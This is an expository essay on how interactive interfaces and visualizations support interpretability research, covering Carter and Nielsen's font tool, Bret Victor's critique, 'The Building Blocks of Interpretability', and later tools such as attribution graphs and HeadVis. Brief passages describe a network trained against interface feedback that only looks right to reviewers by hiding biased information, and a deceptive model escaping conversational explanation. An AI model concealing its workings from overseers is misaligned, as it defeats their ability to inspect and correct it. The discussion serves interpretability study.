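# Interfaces and visualization as thinking tools in interpretability research

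## The argument that interfaces change how people think

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a program that uses a very large number of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its designers choose the structure of those calculations, but the rules it follows come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A network can therefore do a task well without anyone knowing how.

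The calculations run in layers, and each layer contains many units, which researchers also call neurons. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into one number, its activation for that input. Image networks run the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the picture. The activations of one layer therefore fill a three-dimensional block, with two dimensions for position and a third for the channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) studies an image classifier with tens of thousands of neurons and reports that even its hundreds of channels could overwhelm a viewer.

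Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every activation, but the printout explains very little. Suppose unit 3,017 has an activation of 4.2 for a photograph of a dog. The index is arbitrary, the value has no scale known in advance, and its effect on the output depends on thousands of other values. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have access to the exact computation a network performs, but do not regard that as understanding it.

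A person trying to understand a network needs larger pieces that mean something. Researchers call these pieces features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear. Some units respond to a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Researchers therefore often look for a feature in a pattern across many units. They treat a layer's activations as a point in a space, with each unit's activation as one coordinate. A feature can be a direction in that space, along which many coordinates change together in fixed proportions.

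People usually encounter these pieces through an interface, an interactive display for inspecting or changing something. Some researchers think that a good interface not only shows results but also gives people concepts and operations to think with. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) makes the general case for this view. It appeared in Distill, an online journal that published machine-learning research with interactive diagrams. The essay is about tools for creators, such as type designers and illustrators, and makes no argument about interpretability, so its relevance to that field needs a separate argument.

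### Outsourcing thought and transforming it

Carter and Nielsen begin with what people have thought computers are for. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, calculated artillery firing tables in batches, with no real-time interaction. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed that people instead work with computers in real time to extend their own problem-solving. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shortened version of his 1962 report, defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and solve it. This broad definition includes quicker or better comprehension and quicker or better solutions.

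Engelbart treated a person as one part of a system that also included artifacts, working methods, training, and language. Language here meant both the concepts a person uses to sort the world and the symbols for those concepts. A small change in one part could spread through the rest. Engelbart's example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies passages from old drafts. A writer who can easily rearrange text this way can start with a disorderly draft, follow more complicated trains of thought, and take up procedures that would once have taken too much effort. Engelbart also held that no existing theory could evaluate how such a system performs as a whole, so improving one would take experiments.

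Carter and Nielsen distinguish outsourcing cognition from transforming it. A person who outsources asks a machine for an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go, and afterwards thinks much as before. Cognition is transformed when the machine supplies new representations and operations that the person adopts in their own thinking. Carter and Nielsen call these cognitive technologies, and they include words, graphs, maps and algebra among them. Their example of a radical one is Descartes's 1637 method for expressing geometry in algebra. Their everyday example is Photoshop, where a practised user can think of applying the clone stamp to a particular layer, a thought nobody could have had before clone stamps and layers were invented.

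People almost certainly absorb operations in this way, but the Photoshop example does not show whether the new thoughts are better or truer to their subject.

Carter and Nielsen also argue that the most powerful representations tend to look strange at first. In the 1940s Julian Schwinger, Shin'ichirō Tomonaga and Richard Feynman each developed a formulation of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Schwinger and Tomonaga used the kind of algebra physicists already knew, while Feynman drew diagrams. At a workshop in 1948 Schwinger won immediate acclaim and Feynman mystified the audience. The formulations were mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found Feynman's more powerful, and some suspected Schwinger's students of secretly using the diagrams. Carter and Nielsen attribute this initial strangeness to the fact that a new representation shows relationships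 nobody has seen before, and a good one leaves out the familiar to make those relationships vivid.

The episode is good evidence that two notations can express the same content and still differ greatly in what people manage to do with them. It is less useful as a guide for designers, because many strange notations must have failed, and nothing in the story would have helped a physicist in 1948 tell whether Feynman's would succeed. Carter and Nielsen grant that strangeness for its own sake is not useful.

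Carter and Nielsen therefore object to the term "user-friendly". An interface that a novice can use at once is usually built from standard parts in standard combinations, and they compare its ease to that of a formulaic romance novel. They accept such interfaces for mundane tasks. For deeper work, they want an interface to reify the principles of its subject, which means turning abstract ideas into things a user can see and manipulate. Learning the interface would then amount to learning the subject. This standard is demanding because somebody has to know the principles, or the software has to find them, before a designer can build them in.

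### The font tool

The essay's main example is a tool for designing typefaces. A 64 by 64 pixel picture of one letter consists of 4,096 numbers. The tool uses a generative model, a network that produces such pictures from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. James Wexler trained the model on more than 50,000 fonts from the web until it could closely reproduce any of them from some choice of the 40 numbers. Forty numbers are too few to record each pixel separately, so the training favours regularities that many fonts share. As a result, the model can also produce plausible fonts that were not in the collection.

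Take *z* as the list of 40 numbers for some font. To make an operation out of boldness, the tool averages the lists for a set of bold fonts, averages the lists for a set of non-bold fonts, and subtracts:

*b* = average *z* of the bold fonts − average *z* of the non-bold fonts

Carter and Nielsen call *b* the bolding vector. To thicken a font, the tool generates its letters from *z* + *a·b*, and a larger value of *a* gives a bolder result. (The latent vectors in this model must all have the same magnitude, so the tool uses a slightly more elaborate kind of addition.) The same method gives italicizing and condensing vectors. Users can also build their own. To make a control for serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, a user drags five to ten fonts with serifs into one box and five to ten without into another, and the tool computes the direction between the two groups.

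Although the font tool emboldens letters with simple arithmetic, the results follow two heuristics that professional designers use. The tool keeps the enclosed space at the top of a capital A open, and the letter legible, by moving the crossbar down and thickening the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. A naive program that added pixels all round the letter's edges would soon fill that space in. The tool also roughly preserves the height of the letters. Nobody programmed these heuristics, and the model learned them from the fonts.

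Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that strong bolding roughens edges and makes serifs disappear, and that many of the model's fonts lack the tail on the capital Q. They also have a more basic doubt about the method. Adding one constant vector to every font assumes that emboldening is the same change everywhere, but designers embolden serif and sans-serif fonts quite differently. A vector can also capture unintended features. In some models of faces, adding a "smile" vector makes the faces look more feminine, because more of the women than of the men in the training photographs were smiling. Carter and Nielsen wrote that it was poorly understood when and why such vectors work, and they did not expect the technique to last. They expected the interface pattern to remain useful, since other methods could also let people manipulate high-level concepts of their own choosing.

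The essay argues that the font tool is a cognitive technology because users can absorb its operations into their own thinking about type. It reports no study of users who did so, and bases the claim on the tool's design and its similarity to programs such as Photoshop and spreadsheets.

### Victor's test

On 18 November 2017, about two weeks before publication, the interface designer Bret Victor sent Carter and Nielsen a long note on a draft. Victor (2017), in *Is this the civilization we really want?*, criticized the passage about the capital A. The draft described a principle that the model had inferred, the preservation of enclosed space, and claimed that the interface makes this available to the user. Victor asked whether "this" meant the bolded font or knowledge of the principle. In Victor's view, a tool augments people's intelligence only if it leaves them with a better understanding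 of the domain they are working in. A user can get a bolder letter from the font tool without ever noticing the crossbar.

The objection draws on an analogy from Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, in which a bicycle amplifies its rider's effort but a car lets muscles wither. Victor therefore asks whether a tool helps people grow or makes them dependent on it. He cites Sherry Turkle's book *Simulation and its Discontents*, which describes students and practitioners who worked faster with computational tools but understood less. Victor did not share the hope that the font tool would help ordinary people explore type design. He thought it would produce ugly fonts for people who could not tell they were ugly, and that a good book or class could teach those people to see what matters to designers.

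This test is stricter than Engelbart's definition, under which better solutions also count as augmentation. But it matches the ambition Carter and Nielsen set for themselves, since a user who never encounters the principle can hardly absorb it. Carter and Nielsen concede in the published essay that the principle of preserving enclosed space is "merely implicit in the model", and write that it would be better if models identified the important principles they had learned and interfaces made them explicit. They describe that goal as a long way off. Victor disliked even the goal, because if machines discover, recognize and present the principles, very little of the intellectual work remains for people, and the principles machines find may not be the ones people would have found worth seeking.

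Another dispute is whether a tool that keeps its users within the range of realistic fonts or landscapes prevents them from creating anything new. Victor wrote that invention consists in leaving that range, though he acknowledged that a later section of the draft took up the problem. That section distinguishes the everyday craft of recombining good practice, for which Carter and Nielsen think generative tools are promising, from the invention of new principles, as in the work of Picasso or Monet. On invention, they say that artists were already getting interesting results from imperfect models, that designers could add operations that deliberately lead out of the familiar range, and that a sufficiently powerful model might contain abstractions no human expert has found. Victor thought "competent recombination" poorly described what even working font designers do.

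### When the subject is the network itself

The argument carries over to interpretability because latent variables and activations are both numbers inside a network, and features, like the bolding vector, are often directions in a space of such numbers. The font tool gave a name and a control to a direction that meant nothing to someone reading the raw numbers. Researchers who want to understand a network need names and controls for the directions inside it.

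Carter also wrote with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Their essay *Research Debt* (2017) says that good abstractions, notations and visualizations improve "the user interfaces for ideas", and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which they co-wrote, cites it. Evan Hubinger's account of Olah's thinking, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), describes a proposal called microscope AI, in which people would train a network and then study what it has learned instead of letting it act. Olah's example was Google Translate, which currently returns translations, whereas a microscope would give people access to the linguistic knowledge inside it. Hubinger notes that Carter and Nielsen had discussed similar ideas, and the contrast between these two uses of Translate is close to their distinction between outsourcing and transformation.

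In one respect Victor's test is easier to apply here than in type design. A font tool can fail the test and still deliver a usable font. An interpretability tool whose purpose is understanding has nothing else to deliver, and an experimenter can check whether its users know more than they did. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, came close to such a check with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess to a superhuman level. They defined a concept as a direction in the program's activations, as the bolding vector is a direction among latent variables, but they had no human labels to average. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rejected, and searched for the simplest vector *v* such that

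*v·z*⁺ ≥ *v·z*⁻

at each step of the two lines, where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along the rejected one. (For concepts that a plan serves to avoid, they reversed the inequality.) They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not appear to contain.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and tried new ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), reports that their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles per test, so they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. There was no comparison group, since all four were taught, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. One player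 found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it afterwards in another puzzle on the same concept. The study suggests that people can learn something from a network's internal representations, and it shows a possible way to measure that. It offers little evidence about interfaces, because the players learned from worked examples and had no display of the network to explore.

The test is harder to meet in other respects. A type designer can look at an emboldened letter and reject it, but a researcher often has no independent way to check a supposed feature, and may absorb a false concept as easily as a true one. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks and tend to see them. Their example is a unit that an OpenAI team named the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People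 who hear the name may assume that the unit matches the human notion of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words for machine concepts, so that researchers treat each one as unfamiliar and work out what it means. Carter and Nielsen's preference for strange representations has some of the same merit, since a familiar picture or label can hide important differences between a machine concept and a human one.

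*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field has mostly treated explanations as a means to another end, such as debugging. A tool that located every fault but taught its user nothing would serve that end and still fail Victor's test. Kim and colleagues value human understanding for its own sake, and propose that a language model should teach people about its own workings in conversation, adapting to what each person knows. They admit that this approach may miss important behaviour, especially in a deceptive model, and is hard to evaluate because the learner's replies become part of the method. It also brings back Victor's worry about dependency, since the model would determine what to explain and how.

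Carter and Nielsen expected difficulties of this kind. They wrote that helping people think in new ways is a subjective criterion and hard to measure, and they asked where such work should appear and what standards should apply to it. They hoped for a community that would borrow its standards from art, design and mathematics as well as computer science. They proposed to judge the work over the long term by its use: whether creators widely adopt the tools, whether artists develop remarkable new styles with them, and whether scientists in other fields reach an understanding they could not have reached otherwise.

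## How "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" combines its techniques

Three months after Carter and Nielsen published their essay, Carter joined Olah, Satyanarayan and others in applying its ideas to neural networks. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens by criticizing two research communities. Machine-learning researchers had developed powerful methods for examining networks, but studied each method in isolation and neglected the interfaces through which people would use it. Researchers in human-computer interaction had built rich interfaces without engaging deeply with those methods. Olah and colleagues thought this had held back the methods as well as the interfaces, because researchers who weren't trying to combine methods had little reason to make them general enough to combine.

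"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" makes its case by presenting a series of interfaces that readers can operate on the page and explaining how each one is built. It reports no experiment on what users learn from them.

All the demonstrations use GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Olah and colleagues chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. The interfaces might therefore look less convincing on another network. One of the photographs shows a puppy beside a kitten, and two of the competing classes are "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat".

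### Pictures for the channels

Olah and colleagues call each layer's block of activations a cube. In mixed4d, one of the later layers, the cube has 196 positions and hundreds of channels. A user can look at a single cell, which is one neuron, or slice the cube by position or channel. The numbers at one position show everything the layer detected there, and the numbers for one channel show where in the photograph that channel responded.

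To give the channels a meaning, the interfaces rely on feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise. For every pixel, the software calculates how a small change would affect the channel's activation, and then it shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. In its simplest form, each step is

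*x*(new) = *x* + *η* · ∂*a*/∂*x*

where *x* is the image, *a* is the activation and *η* is a small step size. Most of the published images took 2,560 steps, with a more elaborate update rule.

Without further constraints, the result is an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the channel still responds to strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that survive such changes. They also represent the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves instead of separate pixels, and scale the waves so that the fine ones do not dominate. These constraints are the researcher's assumptions about what a natural image looks like, so the finished picture does not come from the network alone.

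Dataset examples, which are real photographs that activate the channel, don't require such assumptions. But a photograph contains many things, and it may not be clear which one activates the channel. A generated picture can help separate the cause from its usual surroundings, though it may show only one of several things that activate the channel. For example, the generated picture for one GoogLeNet channel seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several pictures optimized to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

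The method has not carried over well to newer networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still uses the wave-based version as a standard baseline, but finds that it produces repetitive patterns that are hard to interpret. Its alternative generates an image whose activations in several layers are distributed roughly like those of real photographs, instead of maximizing one activation. The resulting pictures are more recognizable, but they depend on the photographs chosen for reference.

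Once every channel has a picture, the interface can pair activations with those pictures. Olah and colleagues call this pairing a semantic dictionary. When a user points at the puppy's ear, the display ranks the channels at that position by activation and shows the pictures for the strongest ones. In a post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan contrast reporting that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with reporting, from the same numbers, that "the floppy ear detector fired".

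The software can also treat all the activations at a position as one direction and generate a single picture for it. Doing this at every position produces a grid of pictures laid out like the photograph. Another version of the grid scales each picture by the strength of its activations. Across the layers, the pictures progress from edges to textures to recognizable parts such as snouts and ears.

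*Activation Grids*, a programming notebook released with the article, shows how much the drawing method affects this display. If the software generates the 196 pictures independently, some dog snouts may face left and others right, which is distracting. The improved version lets positions with similar activations share part of their picture, so neighbouring pictures tend to match. This makes the grid easier to read, but some of its visual coherence comes from the drawing method.

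### Pictures and words

Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to verbal labels because they think words lose information about what a network has learned. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings. Calling all of them "floppy ear" hides those differences. Some familiar sights, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, have no convenient name, and a network may also learn abstractions that are alien to people. The article therefore recommends using typical examples as symbols, in whatever medium the network processes, such as audio clips for a network that processes sound.

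Olah and colleagues still write "floppy ear" whenever they discuss such a channel in prose. A picture can identify a channel, but it is awkward to use in a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues, who want new words for machine concepts, emphasize that words combine with the rest of a language, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". In a later talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes feature visualizations as "variable names" for neurons. This is a modest and defensible role, since a good variable name reminds a programmer what something is for without fully defining it.

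Satyanarayan later worked on making verbal labels more precise. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, including Satyanarayan, 2025) introduces a small formal language for describing the features of language models. A label in this language can specify, for example, a time of day followed by the exact characters "p.m.". In a study, 24 AI experts read labels and, for each one, wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The formal labels worked at least as well as ordinary English for 9 of the 12 features. One participant took the English description of the "p.m." feature to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out of their phrases.

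The formal labels could also be too brief. One feature responded to days of the week within full sentences, but its formal label led many participants to write a single word such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly. The longer English description led participants to write longer phrases, which activated the feature more. The study supports the complaint that ordinary words are imprecise, but it compared two kinds of label and did not test whether people would have learned more from examples.

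### Tracing a decision

A semantic dictionary shows which channels are active, but an active channel may have little effect on the classification. To estimate the effect, the interfaces use attribution. Olah and colleagues chose a simple linear method and designed the displays so that another method could replace it. For a neuron with activation *a* and a class *c* with score *y*(*c*),

attribution to *c* = *a* × ∂*y*(*c*)/∂*a*

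The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the class's score changes as the activation increases. A positive attribution counts as evidence for the class, and a negative one as evidence against it.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the floppy-ear channel is active at two positions in the photograph, A and B, and a fur channel is also active at A.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Attribution, Labrador | Attribution, tiger cat |
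|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear at A | 4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Floppy ear at B | 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Fur at A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Adding the two floppy-ear rows gives the channel's attribution, which is 3.2 for Labrador and −1.1 for tiger cat, so in this example the channel favours Labrador over tiger cat by 4.3. Adding the two rows for position A gives the attribution for that place in the photograph, which is 2.2 for Labrador and −0.2 for tiger cat. The channel total does not show where the ears are, and the position total does not show that the fur at A favours tiger cat.

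Researchers usually displayed attribution as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the classification. Olah and colleagues object that a single pixel has little meaning and that a saliency map covers only one class at a time. Their spatial display uses a hidden layer, which lies between the network's input and output. It calculates the attribution from each position in that layer to all 1,000 classes and condenses the results into colours. Pointing at a position shows the classes it supports most. The channel display shows the pictures of the most influential channels. A user can point at a channel to see where it was active in the photograph, or click on it to see which channels in earlier layers contributed to it and which in later layers it supported.

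This last operation is the article's best example of interface design changing the research. Researchers had mostly applied attribution to the input and output layers, because pixels and class names have an obvious meaning. Semantic dictionaries made the contents of hidden layers visible, so it became natural to ask how much a curve in one layer contributed to an ear in the next. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation was possible before, but say "it would have been unclear what the results meant". The example shows that a display can lead its designers to a new question, though it is harder to tell from the article whether it does the same for other users.

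The display also influenced the calculation in a less welcome way. GoogLeNet contains steps that pass on only the largest activation in each small area, and these fill the gradients with noise and checkerboard patterns. Olah and colleagues replaced the true gradient at these steps with a smoother one, so that noise wouldn't dominate the spatial displays, and cancelled out the checkerboards. They disclose this in a footnote and provide the code, but a user looking at the smooth map would not know that the gradients had been changed.

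The linear method has since become useful in language models, where Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses gradients to approximate a slower technique for finding the activations that matter.

### A few groups instead of thousands of neurons

These displays can still overwhelm a user. Olah and colleagues estimate that examining all the channels that slightly affect one classification would take hours. Showing individual neurons would preserve the most detail, but there are far too many to inspect, and adding up whole channels or positions loses important information.

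Their solution is matrix factorization, a family of methods for approximating a large table of numbers by multiplying smaller ones. They flatten the cube into a table *A*, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and look for two tables such that

*A* ≈ *P* × *C*

If the user asks for six groups in mixed4d, *P* is a 196-by-6 matrix that gives the strength of each group at each position. *C* has six rows and a column for each channel, and gives the mixture of channels that makes up each group. Suppose several channels for snouts, noses and whiskers become active around the puppy's mouth. One group can then represent them together, with a map of where it occurs and a single picture generated from its mixture of channels. The attribution formula also works for groups, since a group's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its parts.

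Olah and colleagues require all the numbers in *P* and *C* to be zero or positive. Each group can then only add to the reconstruction, so groups cannot cancel each other out. This makes the approximation less efficient, but in their experience the groups seem more independent and meaningful. The requirement also suits GoogLeNet's activations, which are never negative.

The factorization also depends on what the user wants to know. Factoring the activations summarizes what the layer detected, factoring the gradients emphasizes what would change the output, and factoring the attributions emphasizes what produced the current output. The designer chooses the objective and the number of groups, though a user who sees six groups might assume that the network itself has six parts. The software also has to calculate new groups for each photograph.

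Later researchers have looked for groups that hold across many inputs. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2026) applies a related factorization to language models. The resulting features work better for changing a model's behaviour than those from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Factorization therefore remains a competitive way to find units inside a network, as well as being useful for display.

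### A grammar of interfaces

Olah and colleagues describe all these displays with a common grammar. An interface consists of elements, and each element shows content, such as activations or attributions, in a style such as generated pictures or a heatmap. The content belongs to a substrate, usually a layer of the network, which the designer divides into atoms such as neurons, channels, positions or groups. Operations filter the content or transfer it to another substrate.

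In these terms, the display that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" uses mixed4d as its substrate and channels as its atoms. It presents the channels as generated pictures, filters them by their attribution to the two classes, and shows a heatmap of activations when the user points at one. Changing any one of these choices gives a different interface. If the atoms were groups, for example, the same comparison would involve a handful of pictures instead of hundreds.

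The grammar also suggests interfaces that nobody had built. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had developed a method for estimating which training examples most influenced a network's output. Olah and colleagues treat those examples as another substrate, which could connect to any layer. An interface could then show which training photographs most caused the floppy-ear detectors to respond to the puppy, and which most caused those detectors to raise the score for "Labrador retriever". Other proposed interfaces would compare several networks or follow one network through training.

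A grammar like this helps designers notice possibilities and makes some trade-offs explicit, such as between detail and readability. It cannot rank the possibilities by how much they teach, because that depends on the users. Some of its building blocks proved reusable. *Visualizing Weights*, a later Distill article, applies similar methods to a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of its activations.

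### Whether to trust the displays

Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative and devote a section to their reliability. A semantic dictionary is reliable only if a channel means roughly the same thing in every photograph and its picture shows that meaning accurately. Their evidence comes mainly from their earlier work on GoogLeNet, which compared generated pictures with a range of dataset examples and found many channels that seemed to correspond to meaningful ideas. They also found polysemantic channels, such as one in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars, which a single picture of a cat would misrepresent.

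For a channel with mixed meanings, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" suggests showing several pictures or building the semantic dictionary from directions that separate the meanings. It also argues that a detector can be useful to think with even if it sometimes misfires. This is reasonable for an occasional error, but it does not help when most of a channel's behaviour is unexplained. Olah reported in a later talk that the team had systematically studied about 10,000 neurons in the same network and understood about 3,000 of them quite well. A semantic dictionary shows a picture for every channel, including those whose meaning nobody has established.

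Attribution raises a different problem, because contributions are not always separable. In an invented example, a class's score is the floppy-ear activation multiplied by the snout activation. If these are 4 and 3, the score is 12, but the linear formula assigns 12 to the ear and 12 to the snout, for a total of 24. If both activations start at zero and the ear rises first, the score stays at zero until the snout rises, so the snout appears to contribute all 12. If the snout rises first, the ear appears to contribute all 12.

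Olah and colleagues call this path dependence and suggest interfaces could show how severe it is. They trust attribution between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. For layers further apart, they rely on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output is more consistent than attribution to input pixels. They give no measurements to support this, and they acknowledge research showing that many attribution methods are unreliable.

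The most demanding standard in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" is that a trustworthy interface should not cause people to draw false conclusions from the information it displays. An interface could fail this standard even if every number in it were correct, for example if users mistook the six groups for parts of the network. Checking this requires observing users, which the article leaves to future work at the intersection of machine learning and human-computer interaction.

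"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" gave other researchers a way to try its methods. With the article, Olah and colleagues released Lucid, a code library for feature visualization, and notebooks that reproduce the displays in a web browser and accept other photographs. ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, now lists Lucid as archived and last updated in February 2023. Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid to the programming framework PyTorch under the name Lucent.

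Mistakes in an interface would matter more if developers used it to train networks. Olah and colleagues propose that people could give feedback on how a network reaches a decision, as well as on the decision itself, to train it to be right for the right reasons. Nearly all of their methods are differentiable, so training could adjust the network directly to change what the interface shows. They warn that this could produce a network that only looks right in the interface. For example, if reviewers objected to a channel that appeared to detect a person's race, training might remove the bias, or it might spread the same information across many channels whose pictures looked harmless.

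## What researchers report finding with interactive tools

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* demonstrated what its displays could show. Later toolmakers have published case reports describing what they saw in a display, what they suspected, and which experiments they ran next. Many of these reports are about language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token.

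Individual neurons are harder to interpret in a language model than in an image network such as GoogLeNet. Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a likely reason in the Latent Space podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability*. A language model has far fewer neurons than things to represent, such as colours, cities and the streets in those cities, so it seems to store them as overlapping directions. For example, two neurons could represent five concepts as directions arranged like the spokes of a wheel.

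Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these directions. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations *h* and calculates

*z* = *f*(*W·h* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *V·z* + *c*

Here *z* is a much longer list than *h*, often at least 32 times as long, and *f* keeps its entries from being negative. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* so that *ĥ* is close to *h* and only a few entries of *z* are nonzero for any one input. Each entry of *z* is a feature with its own direction in the layer. The same features apply to every input, unlike the groups from matrix factorization.

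The features have no labels, so researchers interpret each one through a feature dashboard. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes software that makes a dashboard by running a large collection of text through the model, sorting the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and showing samples from different levels with the active tokens highlighted. The dashboard also lists the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. In the paper's example, the highlights fall at the ends of plural subjects, which suggests what the feature represents. Because a dashboard starts from texts that activated the feature, it cannot show similar texts that didn't, and researchers have to test for those separately.

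Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had an unusual chance to check their reading of such displays, because they could calculate the activation of addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found "numerous mistakes" in the labels they had based on dataset examples alone. For instance, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the text where it was active. It responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be less accurate for vaguer features, such as those involved in refusing a request.

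### Tracing one answer

Dashboards show which features are active but not how they lead to an answer. Ameisen and colleagues, including Carter and Olah, therefore developed attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

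To build the graph, the software replaces part of the model with features. A language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. A relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from a few active features. The copy is imperfect. In a smaller model that Ameisen and colleagues also studied, it gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they therefore add error terms that make up the difference, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The effect of one feature on another is then

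effect of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

This resembles the attribution formula from 2018, except that the effects on a feature add up exactly to its activation before the final threshold. But the effects are exact only for the rewritten model, which may compute the same output differently from the original.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A pruning step keeps those that most influence the output, and typically removes nine-tenths of the features while reducing the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of features may remain. Researchers explore the graph in an interface where they can click on a feature to see its dashboard and strongest connections, pin the important features, and group those with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

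For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The resulting diagram has one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations seem to be partly right. To test the path through Texas, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

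This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, and the evidence doesn't depend on the accuracy of the whole graph. Other checks in the paper are weaker because the intervention method holds part of the model fixed, so some effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and put the most weight on changes in the output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which left less room to adjust their interpretation to fit the results.

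The method takes a lot of work and often fails. Anthropic estimates that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published cases as successes and a biased sample. They also judged for themselves whether an insight was satisfying, and someone who had misread a graph might feel satisfied too.

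Attribution graphs also leave out how the model directs its attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text in which "Aunt" appears again after an earlier mention of "Aunt Sally". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model retrieved that word instead of another.

### Looking at attention heads

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for this missing part. For the current token, an attention head calculates a list of numbers called a query, and for each available token a list called a key. The match between them gives a score:

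score(*i*, *j*) = *q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*)

The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and researchers say it attends to the tokens with large weights. It then copies information from those tokens to the current position. Two separate parts of the head determine where it attends and what it copies.

HeadVis opens with a scatter plot of a model's attention heads, which users can arrange by various measurements to find unusual ones. Choosing a head shows passages where it attended strongly, and pointing at a token shows where the head attended from there. Other views list the tokens involved most often and plot the head's activations as a cloud of points. The tool can also split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from each of the two tokens. This works because the query and the key are each built from features, so their product has one term for every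 pair. Luger and colleagues used these views to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

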